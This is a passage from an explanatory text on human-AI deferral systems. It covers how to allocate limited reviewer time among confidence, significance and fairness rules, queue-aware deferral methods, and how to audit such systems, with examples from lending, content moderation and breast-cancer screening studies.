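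## Combining the rules when reviewers' time is limited

If a lender gives its reviewers enough time for each file, they get through fewer files. Confidence thresholds, significance triggers and fairness rules then have to share a limited number of reviews, and they often select different applicants.

### Where the rules conflict

The table shows four applications to the fictitious lender, with the error rates from the running example.

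| Application | Rule that defers it | Model's error rate | Reviewers' error rate | Effect of a review on expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with an unreadable document | Confidence threshold | 40% | 10% | −0.30 |
| Hard, with a thin credit file | Confidence threshold | 40% | 50% | +0.10 |
| Easy, for a loan that would prevent an eviction | Significance trigger | 5% | 11.25% | +0.0625 |
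| Easy, picked to equalize a rate between groups | Fairness-driven deferral | 5% | 11.25% | +0.0625 |

Deferring the thin file is a mistake, which the lender can avoid by comparing the model's accuracy with its reviewers'. The reasons for deferring the two easy applications have nothing to do with accuracy, so someone at the lender has to decide how many reviews and extra mistakes those reasons justify.

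### An order for using the reviews

A lender with a fixed amount of reviewing time can proceed in four steps:

1. Set aside the cases that a human must decide by law or under the lender's own policy.
2. Rank the rest by the expected errors that each minute of review avoids, and leave out any case on which the reviewer is likely to do worse than the model.
3. Check the chosen fairness measure over all final decisions, and exchange some cases for others if the gap between groups is too large.
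4. Fix in advance what happens to a case that nobody can review in time.

If some mistakes do more harm than others, the second step should multiply the errors avoided by the harm each would have done, as in the formula for higher stakes.

Accounting for review time can change the ranking. Suppose an employer's letter takes ten minutes to check and a middling application takes two. Reviewing the letter avoids 0.3 errors, or 0.03 per minute. Reviewing the middling application avoids 0.0875 errors (20% minus 11.25%), or about 0.044 per minute. The middling applications should therefore come first.

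A lender could also combine all the rules in one optimization problem, as Charusaie and Samadi do with review budgets, fairness limits and compulsory deferrals. Their rule sometimes has to choose between cases at random, because finding the best non-random rule is NP-hard.

### Spending 150 reviews

Suppose the lender's reviewers are salaried, every review takes the same time, and they can review 150 of every 1,000 applications. Without mandatory cases, the lender would defer the 100 applications with unreadable documents and 50 middling ones. Now suppose its policy requires a human decision on 60 easy applications because of what is at stake for the applicants.

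| | No mandatory reviews | 60 mandatory reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Easy applications reviewed | 0 | 60 |
| Unreadable documents reviewed | 100 | 90 |
| Middling applications reviewed | 50 | 0 |
| Expected errors on all 1,000 applications | 130.6 | 141.75 |

The policy adds about 11 errors, which come from three sources. The reviewers make 3.75 more mistakes on the 60 easy applications than the model would. Only 90 places remain for the 100 applications with unreadable documents, so the lender loses 10 of those reviews at 0.3 errors each, or 3 errors. It also loses the 50 middling reviews, which would have avoided another 4.4. (If it paid 0.1 per review, it would not have bought those 50 reviews anyway, and the policy would add only 6.75 errors.)

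In return, 60 people get an individual hearing from someone accountable for the result, and the lender complies with the law if it requires a human decision. But the 3.75 extra mistakes affect the same people the policy is supposed to protect.

The lender can reduce the number of errors the policy adds by defining the mandatory group more narrowly. With 30 mandatory reviews instead of 60, it can review all the unreadable documents and 20 middling applications, and the policy adds 4.5 errors instead of 11. Halving the group cuts the added errors by more than half because the first mandatory reviews displace only middling applications, where a review prevents fewer errors than it does for unreadable documents.

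### Narrowing a gap within the budget

The applicants fall into the same two groups as before, with 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. Suppose 60 of the unreadable documents come from group A and 40 from group B, and the 60 mandatory cases are split in proportion to group size, with 48 in A and 12 in B. The lender wants to bring the groups' overall error rates closer together.

| Use of the 90 remaining reviews | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Gap in points | Total errors |
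|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable documents, chosen at random | 13.1% | 18.5% | 5.4 | 141.75 |
| 50 unreadable documents from A, all 40 from B | 13.3% | 17.9% | 4.6 | 141.75 |
| 30 unreadable documents from A, all 40 from B, 20 middling applications from B | 14.0% | 17.0% | 3.0 | 146 |

The lender can narrow the gap from 5.4 to 4.6 points without making any more mistakes. It has to leave 10 unreadable documents unreviewed in any case, and all unreadable documents are equally worth reviewing, so it can choose all 10 from group A. Narrowing the gap further means making more mistakes overall. Each time the lender reviews a middling application from B instead of an unreadable document from A, it prevents 0.3 fewer errors in A and 0.0875 more in B. Twenty of these exchanges narrow the gap from 4.6 to 3 points and add 4.25 errors. Nearly half of that reduction in the gap comes from making more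 mistakes about group A.

Choosing cases by group membership also carries the risk of direct discrimination, even when it costs no accuracy.

### What happens to the overflow

The lender has 10 unreadable documents left over. If the model decides them, it will make 4 errors on average, compared with 1 for the reviewers. The lender can instead hold them for the reviewers until the next day, but only if the reviewers have time that day. Holding documents therefore helps after an unusually busy day, but not when there are always too few reviewers. If 100 such applications arrive every day and reviewers can take 90, the backlog grows by 10 a day, and after 18 days a new application has two full days of work ahead of it.

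A provisional decision suits cases where it is easy to undo. A platform can hide a post now and restore it after a review, but a lender can't easily take back a loan that the applicant has spent. In cases that must go to a human, a provisional refusal by the model may do the harm that the human decision was meant to prevent.

The third option is to decide in the person's favour by default. A benefits agency, for example, could keep paying a claimant until a reviewer has looked at the case. The agency then bears the cost of the delay, which gives it a reason to hire enough reviewers, but it will pay some claims that it should have stopped.

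Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against training the classifier and the deferral rule together in practice. A classifier trained this way specializes in the cases that aren't deferred. If several reviewers are off sick, it has to decide cases it never learned to handle well. A lender that expects overflow should check its model's accuracy on the cases the model normally defers.

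### Why a fixed threshold fails when arrivals vary

A threshold that produces 150 deferrals on an average day may produce 100 on a quiet day and 200 on a busy one. On the quiet day, reviewers are idle a third of the time while the model makes mistakes they could have prevented. On the busy day, 50 cases have to wait.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem for social media platforms. They note that Facebook reported about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. In their model, each post has a type, which represents all the information the software has about it, and an amount of harm per period, which is negative for a harmless post and which only a reviewer can see. The software decides whether to keep or remove the post for now, whether to queue it for review, and which queued post reviewers should look at next.

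People view a post of type k for ℓ_k periods. Let r_k be the expected loss per period if the software makes the better choice between keeping and removing the post. The expected loss over the post's lifetime is r_k · ℓ_k without a review, but a review limits it to r_k for each period the post waits to be reviewed.

A simple case shows how badly a fixed threshold can do. One post arrives each period, and reviewers finish a review in half of the periods. Because all posts are of the same type, a fixed threshold must send either all of them to review or none. If it sends none, the platform wastes its reviewers, who could have checked half of the posts. If it sends all of them, the queue grows by one post every two periods, until posts wait so long that people have stopped viewing them by the time they are reviewed.

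Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, makes admission depend on the queue. It sends a post of type k to review if

β · r_k · ℓ_k ≥ Q_k,

where Q_k is the number of posts of that type already waiting. With K types and a longest lifetime of ℓ_max, they set β = 1/√(K · ℓ_max). For two types that both live for 200 periods, β is 1/20. A type with an expected loss of 0.5 per period then gets a review as long as five or fewer such posts are waiting, and a type with an expected loss of 0.1 only if at most one is waiting. When a reviewer is free, the rule picks the type with the largest product of queue length and reviewing speed, and takes the oldest post of that type.

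The rule works because a longer queue raises the threshold for sending a post to a reviewer. The queue grows when reviewers' time is scarce and shrinks when it is plentiful, so the software doesn't have to forecast how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be at work.

Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an idealized benchmark that reviews every admitted post immediately and can shift capacity within windows of w periods. BACID's average loss per period exceeds the benchmark's by at most the order of w√(K · ℓ_max) + K. If posts live 100 times as long, the main term of this bound grows about 10 times, whereas the excess loss under a fixed threshold can grow 100 times. They also prove that, in the worst case, no deterministic rule that stays the same over time can avoid an excess that grows with √ℓ_max. These results describe how the loss grows but not how large it is on a real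 platform. In their simulations, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue.

If a platform has to learn the r_k from its own reviews, it may never get data on some types of post. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, texts are as likely to be harmful as harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful. The software starts with accurate data on texts but none on videos. The queue for texts is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video, and the software leaves nearly all of the harmful ones up. Favouring unfamiliar types when deciding which posts to admit for review doesn't help, because the videos are admitted but still not reviewed. Lykouris and Weng solve this by adding a separate queue, which reviewers serve first. It holds at most one post, chosen because its label would improve later decisions.

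Their model assumes that reviewers always recognize harm. A lender with fallible reviewers can use the same idea by deferring an application only if review would avoid more errors than a threshold that rises with the length of the queue. Suppose the threshold is 0.005 errors times the number of cases waiting. The lender then defers a middling application if fewer than 18 cases are waiting and an unreadable document if fewer than 60 are. It never defers a thin file. Mandatory cases join the queue however long it is, which raises the threshold for other applications.

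A drawback is that two applicants with identical files may be treated differently because one applied on a busy day. If one group tends to apply at busy times, for example just before the rent is due, its members will get fewer reviews. The lender should include this effect when it checks the fairness measure.

### A language model with congested experts

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best threshold for every queue length. A language model answers one question at a time, and software either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for human experts, who are always right. A wrong answer costs c_e, a review costs c_exp, and each question in the queue costs c_hold per round. If the model's answers at a given confidence level are right with probability h, the best policy is to defer when

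c_e · (1 − h) > M(b).

M(b) is the total loss from adding a question to a queue of length b, including the review, the wait and the delay for questions that arrive later. Chow's rule still applies, but the loss from deferral rises with the length of the queue, so the threshold for h is 1 − M(b)/c_e.

In the last round no more questions will arrive, so M(b) is easy to calculate. If experts finish one review per round with probability μ, it equals

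c_exp + c_hold · ((b + 1)/μ − 1),

where the last bracket is the expected wait in rounds. The experiments used c_e = 1, c_exp = 0.25, c_hold = 0.03 and μ = 0.35, which gives these thresholds:

| Questions already waiting | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

Without a queue, the threshold would be 75%. The thresholds in earlier rounds are no higher than those in the table, because a deferral can also delay later questions.

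The software starts without h and has to estimate it from the questions experts have finished reviewing, since no one checks the answers it accepts. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, software that relies on their average accuracy may start accepting every answer at that level, and no further reviews would correct the estimate. KL-PBD, the algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews so far, and applies the best policy for that estimate. When there are few reviews, the estimate is low, so the software defers more questions and gathers more evidence, though it still defers fewer when the queue is long.

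Their guarantee limits regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. Over T questions with K confidence levels, regret grows at most like √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. With four times as many questions, this limit roughly doubles, so the limit per question roughly halves. If the accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

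The tests ran two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the confidence score was the share of answers that agreed. This score was almost useless on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the score as the probability of being right did well on the mathematics problems, but on the medical questions its regret was 20 to 65 times that of the best method, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD.

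Taking the queue into account also helped a lot when experts were slow, but it was unnecessary when they could finish each review before the next question arrived. The experiments simulated the queue and used reference answers in place of experts' answers, so they don't show how well the method works when experts make mistakes. The researchers also mention that experts may take longer on questions that are hard for the model, which their analysis doesn't account for.

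### Limits for each reviewer

A lender with several loan officers has to decide who gets each case as well as which cases to defer. An obvious method is to give each case to the officer most likely to be right and to move on to the next best when that officer is full. This can waste the best officer's time. Suppose two officers each have room for one more file, and these are their chances of being right:

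| | Officer 1 | Officer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| File X | 95% | 90% |
| File Y | 90% | 60% |

If file X comes first, it goes to officer 1, which leaves file Y to officer 2. The expected number of correct decisions is then 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the two assignments would raise it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

DeCCaF, a method by Alves and colleagues, avoids this by assigning a whole batch of cases at once, such as one day's work. One model estimates the probability that the classifier is right about a case, and another estimates the same for each reviewer. A solver then looks for the assignment with the highest total of these probabilities, within a limit on the number of cases each reviewer can take. The limits can change every day without retraining, for example when someone is on holiday. DeCCaF also needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case, which is what most organizations have.

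They tested it on applications to open bank accounts, about 1% of which were fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and DeCCaF divided the alerts among a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and costs, it was significantly better than the alternatives in five and inconclusive in one. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% in the cost of mistakes. In one typical scenario, where missing a fraud costs 1, the costs per 100 alerts were:

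| Method | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Classifier decides every alert | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Best analyst first, then the next best | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

Of the last two methods, the older one also estimates accuracy with a separate model for each analyst, while DeCCaF uses a shared model. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better estimates rather than from assigning cases in batches. The tests gave the classifier and each analyst roughly a tenth of the alerts, so they show the benefit of choosing who gets which case, but not how many cases to defer.

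Assigning cases by skill can be unfair to staff. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, their measured accuracy drops, and a manager may conclude that they have become worse. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving each analyst randomly selected cases and comparing analysts only on those.

### Reviewers who tire during the day

There is evidence that reviewers can become less accurate as they work through their cases, but a limit on the number of cases treats every review as equally reliable. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the fatigue-aware method, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. Mou and colleagues found nine crowdworkers labelling photographs for CIFAR-10H whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session, even though they had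 passed the attention checks.

In the fatigue-aware method, a reviewer's accuracy depends on ρ, the number of cases they have decided so far. After a short warm-up it follows the curve

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m))),

where w_peak is the reviewer's best accuracy, w_base is the level to which it sinks, m is the number of cases at which it is halfway down, and k sets how steep the decline is. With a peak of 95% and a base of 50%, accuracy is 72.5% at the halfway point. The method learns by trial and error in simulated sessions when a deferral is worth the accuracy it costs on later cases.

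It also keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit. For instance, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65% of cases deferred so that the model would decide about 40%. During training, the penalty for deferring rises when the share of cases deferred is above the upper limit, and a penalty for deferring too little rises when it is below the lower one. The limits apply to the average over many sessions, so the workload on a single day can still fall outside them.

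The method worked even for simulated reviewers whose fatigue curves it had not been trained on. But all of these reviewers followed the same formula, in which difficult cases are no more tiring than easy ones and a lunch break has no effect. A lender therefore can't use the results to decide how many files an officer should review or when to schedule breaks.

Fatigue also makes the order of reviews matter. Suppose the fictitious lender's reviewers get 10% of the unreadable documents wrong when fresh and 20% when tired. If they do the 60 mandatory cases first and are tired for the last 45 of the 90 documents, they make 4.5 more mistakes than if they had stayed fresh. If they leave the mandatory cases until the end, tired reviewers will decide the cases of the applicants with the most to lose. The lender can avoid both problems by spreading the reviews over more people or setting a lower daily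 limit, which means hiring more reviewers or deferring fewer cases.

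## Testing and auditing a deferral system

Once the fictitious lender has chosen its rules and reviewers, it needs to find out whether the system decides better than the model or the reviewers would alone. It can start with 1,000 old applications whose outcomes it knows. The model decides all of them, the reviewers do the same without seeing the outcomes, and the lender works out what the combined system would have decided. The table shows the results if the system defers only the 100 applications with unreadable documents, 60 from group A and 40 from group B.

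| | Model alone | Reviewers alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 16.5% | 15% | 13.5% |
| Error rate in group A | 14.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Error rate in group B | 23.5% | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Deferral rate in group A | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Deferral rate in group B | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The three columns can be compared only if they cover the same applications. On the 100 deferred applications, the reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, and the model would have been wrong 40% of the time. The model is wrong on 13.9% of the applications it decides itself, so comparing error rates on the cases each one decides would make the reviewers and the model look almost equally good.

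A full test also counts false positives and false negatives separately in each group and records how long people wait. It should report the longest waits as well as the average, because the average can be two days even when a few applicants waited a month.

### Measuring the effect on the deferred cases

The combined system is 3 percentage points more accurate than the model across all applications, but 30 points more accurate on the deferred ones. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that the overall gain equals the gain on deferred cases multiplied by the deferral rate. The paper recommends reporting the gain on deferred cases, since it measures what the reviewers contribute to the cases they decide.

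Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets. On chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred male patients by up to 26 percentage points. The gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically different from zero. Their conclusion that deferral helped male patients but not female ones is too strong, because a small sample can hide a real benefit and they don't report a test of the difference between the two groups. Still, a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this possible difference.

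If an auditor can't see what the model would have decided on the deferred cases, perhaps because the system's owner won't disclose it, the auditor can compare cases just on either side of the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. In the earlier version of the lender example, reviewers get 15% of all cases wrong and the threshold is 75%. The error rate is therefore 15% just below the threshold, where reviewers decide, and 25% just above it, where the model decides. The difference of 10 points matches the cost of a review, 0.1 units, so the threshold is in the right place. If the difference were larger, the lender should defer more.

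This method needs many cases near the threshold and gives no information about cases far from it. On the real datasets, many of Palomba and colleagues' estimates were too uncertain to show any effect. The method also assumes that the cases on either side of the threshold are alike, which fails if loan officers can adjust an applicant's details until the score crosses it.

### Why replaying old decisions can mislead

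A replay assumes that reviewers would decide each case after launch as they did before. But deferral changes the mix of cases they see, and in the galaxy experiment a lopsided mix cut people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. If the lender's reviewers lost as much accuracy, they would get 20 of the 100 unreadable documents wrong instead of 10, and system error would be 14.5%, while the replay would still show 13.5%.

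The best-known medical test of deferral was run on past cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed largely at Google and published in a journal in 2023. CoDoC learns from past cases when clinicians do better than an already trained diagnostic model, based on the model's confidence score. The main test used scans of 25,856 women screened for breast cancer at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Within 39 months, 414 of them had a confirmed cancer.

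| | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC beat both the model and the readers while using 1.4 fewer human readings per woman. The setting that finds more cancers raises the share of women without cancer who get a false alarm from 3.9% to 4.9%. Dvijotham and colleagues count this as no worse than the human readers because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. They also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis, and found that for two of them, no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have significantly improved the results.

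In live use, the CoDoC model would decide most scans without a radiologist. In the test, radiologists had read every scan years earlier, in the usual mix of easy and hard cases, and no woman's care was affected. The results show that the model and the radiologists made different mistakes, but the test didn't measure how radiologists would perform if they saw only the harder scans that the model passed to them.

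### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised trial assigns each new application at random to the deferral system or the old process. Any difference in results then comes from the system or from luck, and luck has a smaller effect in a larger trial. The lender needs about 2,200 applications in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in system error from 16.5% to 13.5%.

A trial that assigns applications at random can still be biased if the same people work on both halves. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the score, or might apply patterns learned from it to cases without a score. Either way, the trial would underestimate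 how much the score would influence a judge who always saw it.

The judge followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who call this the first field trial of its kind, the score made no significant difference to the rates of false positives and false negatives. That may mean that the score doesn't improve decisions, but the design may also have hidden an effect. (The trial tested advice, not deferral.)

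The lender can reduce this problem by randomly assigning loan officers as well as applications, so that some officers work only with the deferral system and others only with the old process. It then needs enough officers on each side, because with only two, one exceptionally good officer could decide the result.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends them money. If half of the model's decisions are refusals and it is equally accurate on approvals and refusals, about 82 of its 165 errors are refusals of applicants who would have repaid, and the lender's records show none of these errors. If the lender judged the system only by recorded errors, a system that refused everyone would appear to make none.

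Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Refused applicants would not necessarily have repaid as often as approved ones with similar files. If loan officers refused people partly because of something they heard on the phone, the two groups differ in ways that the files don't show.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a partial remedy from research on bail, which relies on courts that assign cases to judges at random. A lender could do the same with loan officers. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 randomly chosen applications. The strict one approves 500, of whom 50 default, and the lenient one approves 600, of whom 90 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 100 approvals led to 40 defaults, so 60 of those 100 applicants repaid. This gives the lender an estimate of how often people refused only by the strict officer would repay. The lender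 still doesn't know how often people refused by both would repay. The bail researchers had the same problem with defendants whom every judge would detain, and could only try out different assumptions about them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn about omitted payoffs, which are considerations besides the predicted outcome that influence a decision. For example, a judge may jail someone as punishment rather than because of a forecast. If the lender asks reviewers to consider whether an applicant had a good excuse for missed payments, it shouldn't assess the reviewers only on whether that applicant repays.

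Deferral also creates a second blind spot, because people who review only deferred cases don't see the mistakes the model makes with high confidence. A platform that removes a harmless post, for example, may never learn of the mistake if the author doesn't complain. The lender could check the model's doubtful cases for years and still have no evidence about the 900 in every 1,000 applications that the model decides alone.

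### Reviewing some confident cases at random

The remedy is to have people review a random sample of automated cases. The sample size comes from the same calculation used earlier for held-out cases. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%, an organization that finds no error in 300 random cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. One error in 300 raises this limit to about 1.6%, and two errors raise it to 2.1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

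The limit applies to the whole population the sample comes from. Of the lender's 500 easy applications, 60 come from group B, so a random sample of 300 contains about 36 from that group. Finding no error in those 36 shows only that the group's error rate is below 8%. To claim a rate below 1% for each group, the lender has to draw 300 cases from each.

An audit's accuracy depends on its reviewers. The fictitious lender's reviewers get 11.25% of easy applications wrong, compared with 5% for the model. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a reviewer will disagree with the model on about 45 of 300 easy applications, and the model will be right on 32 of those. The lender should use later repayments where it has them, or ask two officers to check every document. At 0.5 units per case, 300 such reviews cost 150 units. A lender with 30,000 applications a year could afford that,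 since deferring the unreadable documents saves it 600 units a year.

Auditors shouldn't know what the model decided or which files are part of the audit. The lender can mix the audit files with the deferred ones so that auditors can't tell them apart. It can also take more files from just above the threshold, where errors are more likely, as long as it gives those files less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

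When a condition is rare, a model can miss every case and still have a low error rate. In a large German screening study, the programme detected breast cancer in about 0.6% of the women. A model that declared every scan normal would be wrong about only those women, and would have about a 15% chance of passing an audit of 300 random scans. A hospital has to measure what share of actual cancers the model misses, which takes far more scans or a sample chosen to include enough cancers.

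### What breast-screening studies left to the machine

That German study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women, while slightly fewer women had to come back for more tests. The software tagged some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious. It made no final decisions, and two radiologists still read every scan.

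PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it for scans tagged normal but switched to their old software for the rest. This put more suspicious scans into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable scans. Without the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

Radiologists in PRAIM read every scan, so the study also audited the software's high-confidence cases. They found 45 cancers among 262,055 scans tagged normal, about one in 5,800. However, they didn't always check independently of the software. Radiologists who used it spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on untagged scans. The count also leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

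Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, reading work would have fallen by 57% and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. This scenario is close to real deferral, but it is another replay, so it doesn't capture how radiologists' judgment might change if they saw only the more suspicious scans.

Finding more cancers isn't a benefit in itself. Much of the increase was in very early cancers, some of which might never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, because they reveal mistakes in cases the programme had judged clear.

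MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with almost 106,000 women, compared AI-supported reading of scans with having two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9 and two read scans with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

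| | With AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final results in which the true effect of AI support on interval cancers could lie anywhere between a fall of 35% and a rise of 18%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out a rise of 20%, which they did. The work of reading mammograms fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

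MASAI is the strongest of these studies, but it tested only how many people should read a scan. At least one radiologist read every scan, so it doesn't show that a hospital could safely let the model clear women on its own. It also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the scans, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

A third study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to replacing a person. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist and the software together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans with a high enough risk score went to a conference of radiologists even if no radiologist had picked them out. Here, too, people made the final decision to recall.

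### When being selected for review does harm

A test that counts only wrong final decisions leaves out any harm caused by a review that ends in the right decision. In PRAIM, 19,330 women had to return for further tests, and about 16,400 of them turned out not to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues note that such false alarms can cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary invasive procedures.

Selection can do much more damage when officials treat it as grounds for suspicion. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose childcare benefit claims for staff to check by hand. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether claimants held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. The model was part of a wider scandal in which officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, often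 over small mistakes. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

Human review was part of what harmed these families. An agency that defers cases should therefore record how many innocent people it selects for review, how this differs between groups, and what happens to those people until their cases are decided.

### Signs of failure after launch

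If the deferral rate rises, the applications may have changed or someone may have updated the model. The lender normally defers about 100 of every 1,000 applications, and the number will seldom exceed 120 by chance. A sudden fall is just as worrying, since the model may have become overconfident. In Norwegian screening data, a newer version of the software used in MASAI gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A clinic that installed the update would send different women to a second reader without changing its rule. The lender should therefore repeat its tests after every update.

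Reviewers who agree with nearly all of the model's decisions may have stopped judging for themselves. On unreadable documents, the model is right 60% of the time and the reviewers 90%, so they should agree on about 58% of cases if they judge independently. Agreement of 95% would suggest that the reviewers are copying the model, though the model may also have improved. The lender can check by mixing in closed files on which the model was wrong and counting how many of those errors the reviewers correct. In PRAIM, radiologists changed their assessment after 48% of the alerts they saw, so they were not simply following the software.

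Gaps between groups take longer to measure reliably, because with 200 applicants from group B in each batch, their error rate can easily move 5 points in either direction by chance. The lender should combine several batches before it concludes that a gap is widening. It can track deferral rates and waiting times straight away, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to repay.

A growing queue means the system defers more cases than its reviewers can handle. The age of the oldest case is a useful measure, since reviewers can keep the queue short by picking easy files first. They can also keep it short by rushing, so the lender should check the time they spend on each file. The lender should count all the time people spend on a case, including second opinions and appeals, because work can move elsewhere. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, for example, warn in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer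 screening* that replacing the second reader with software may simply shift work to the radiologists who settle disagreements.
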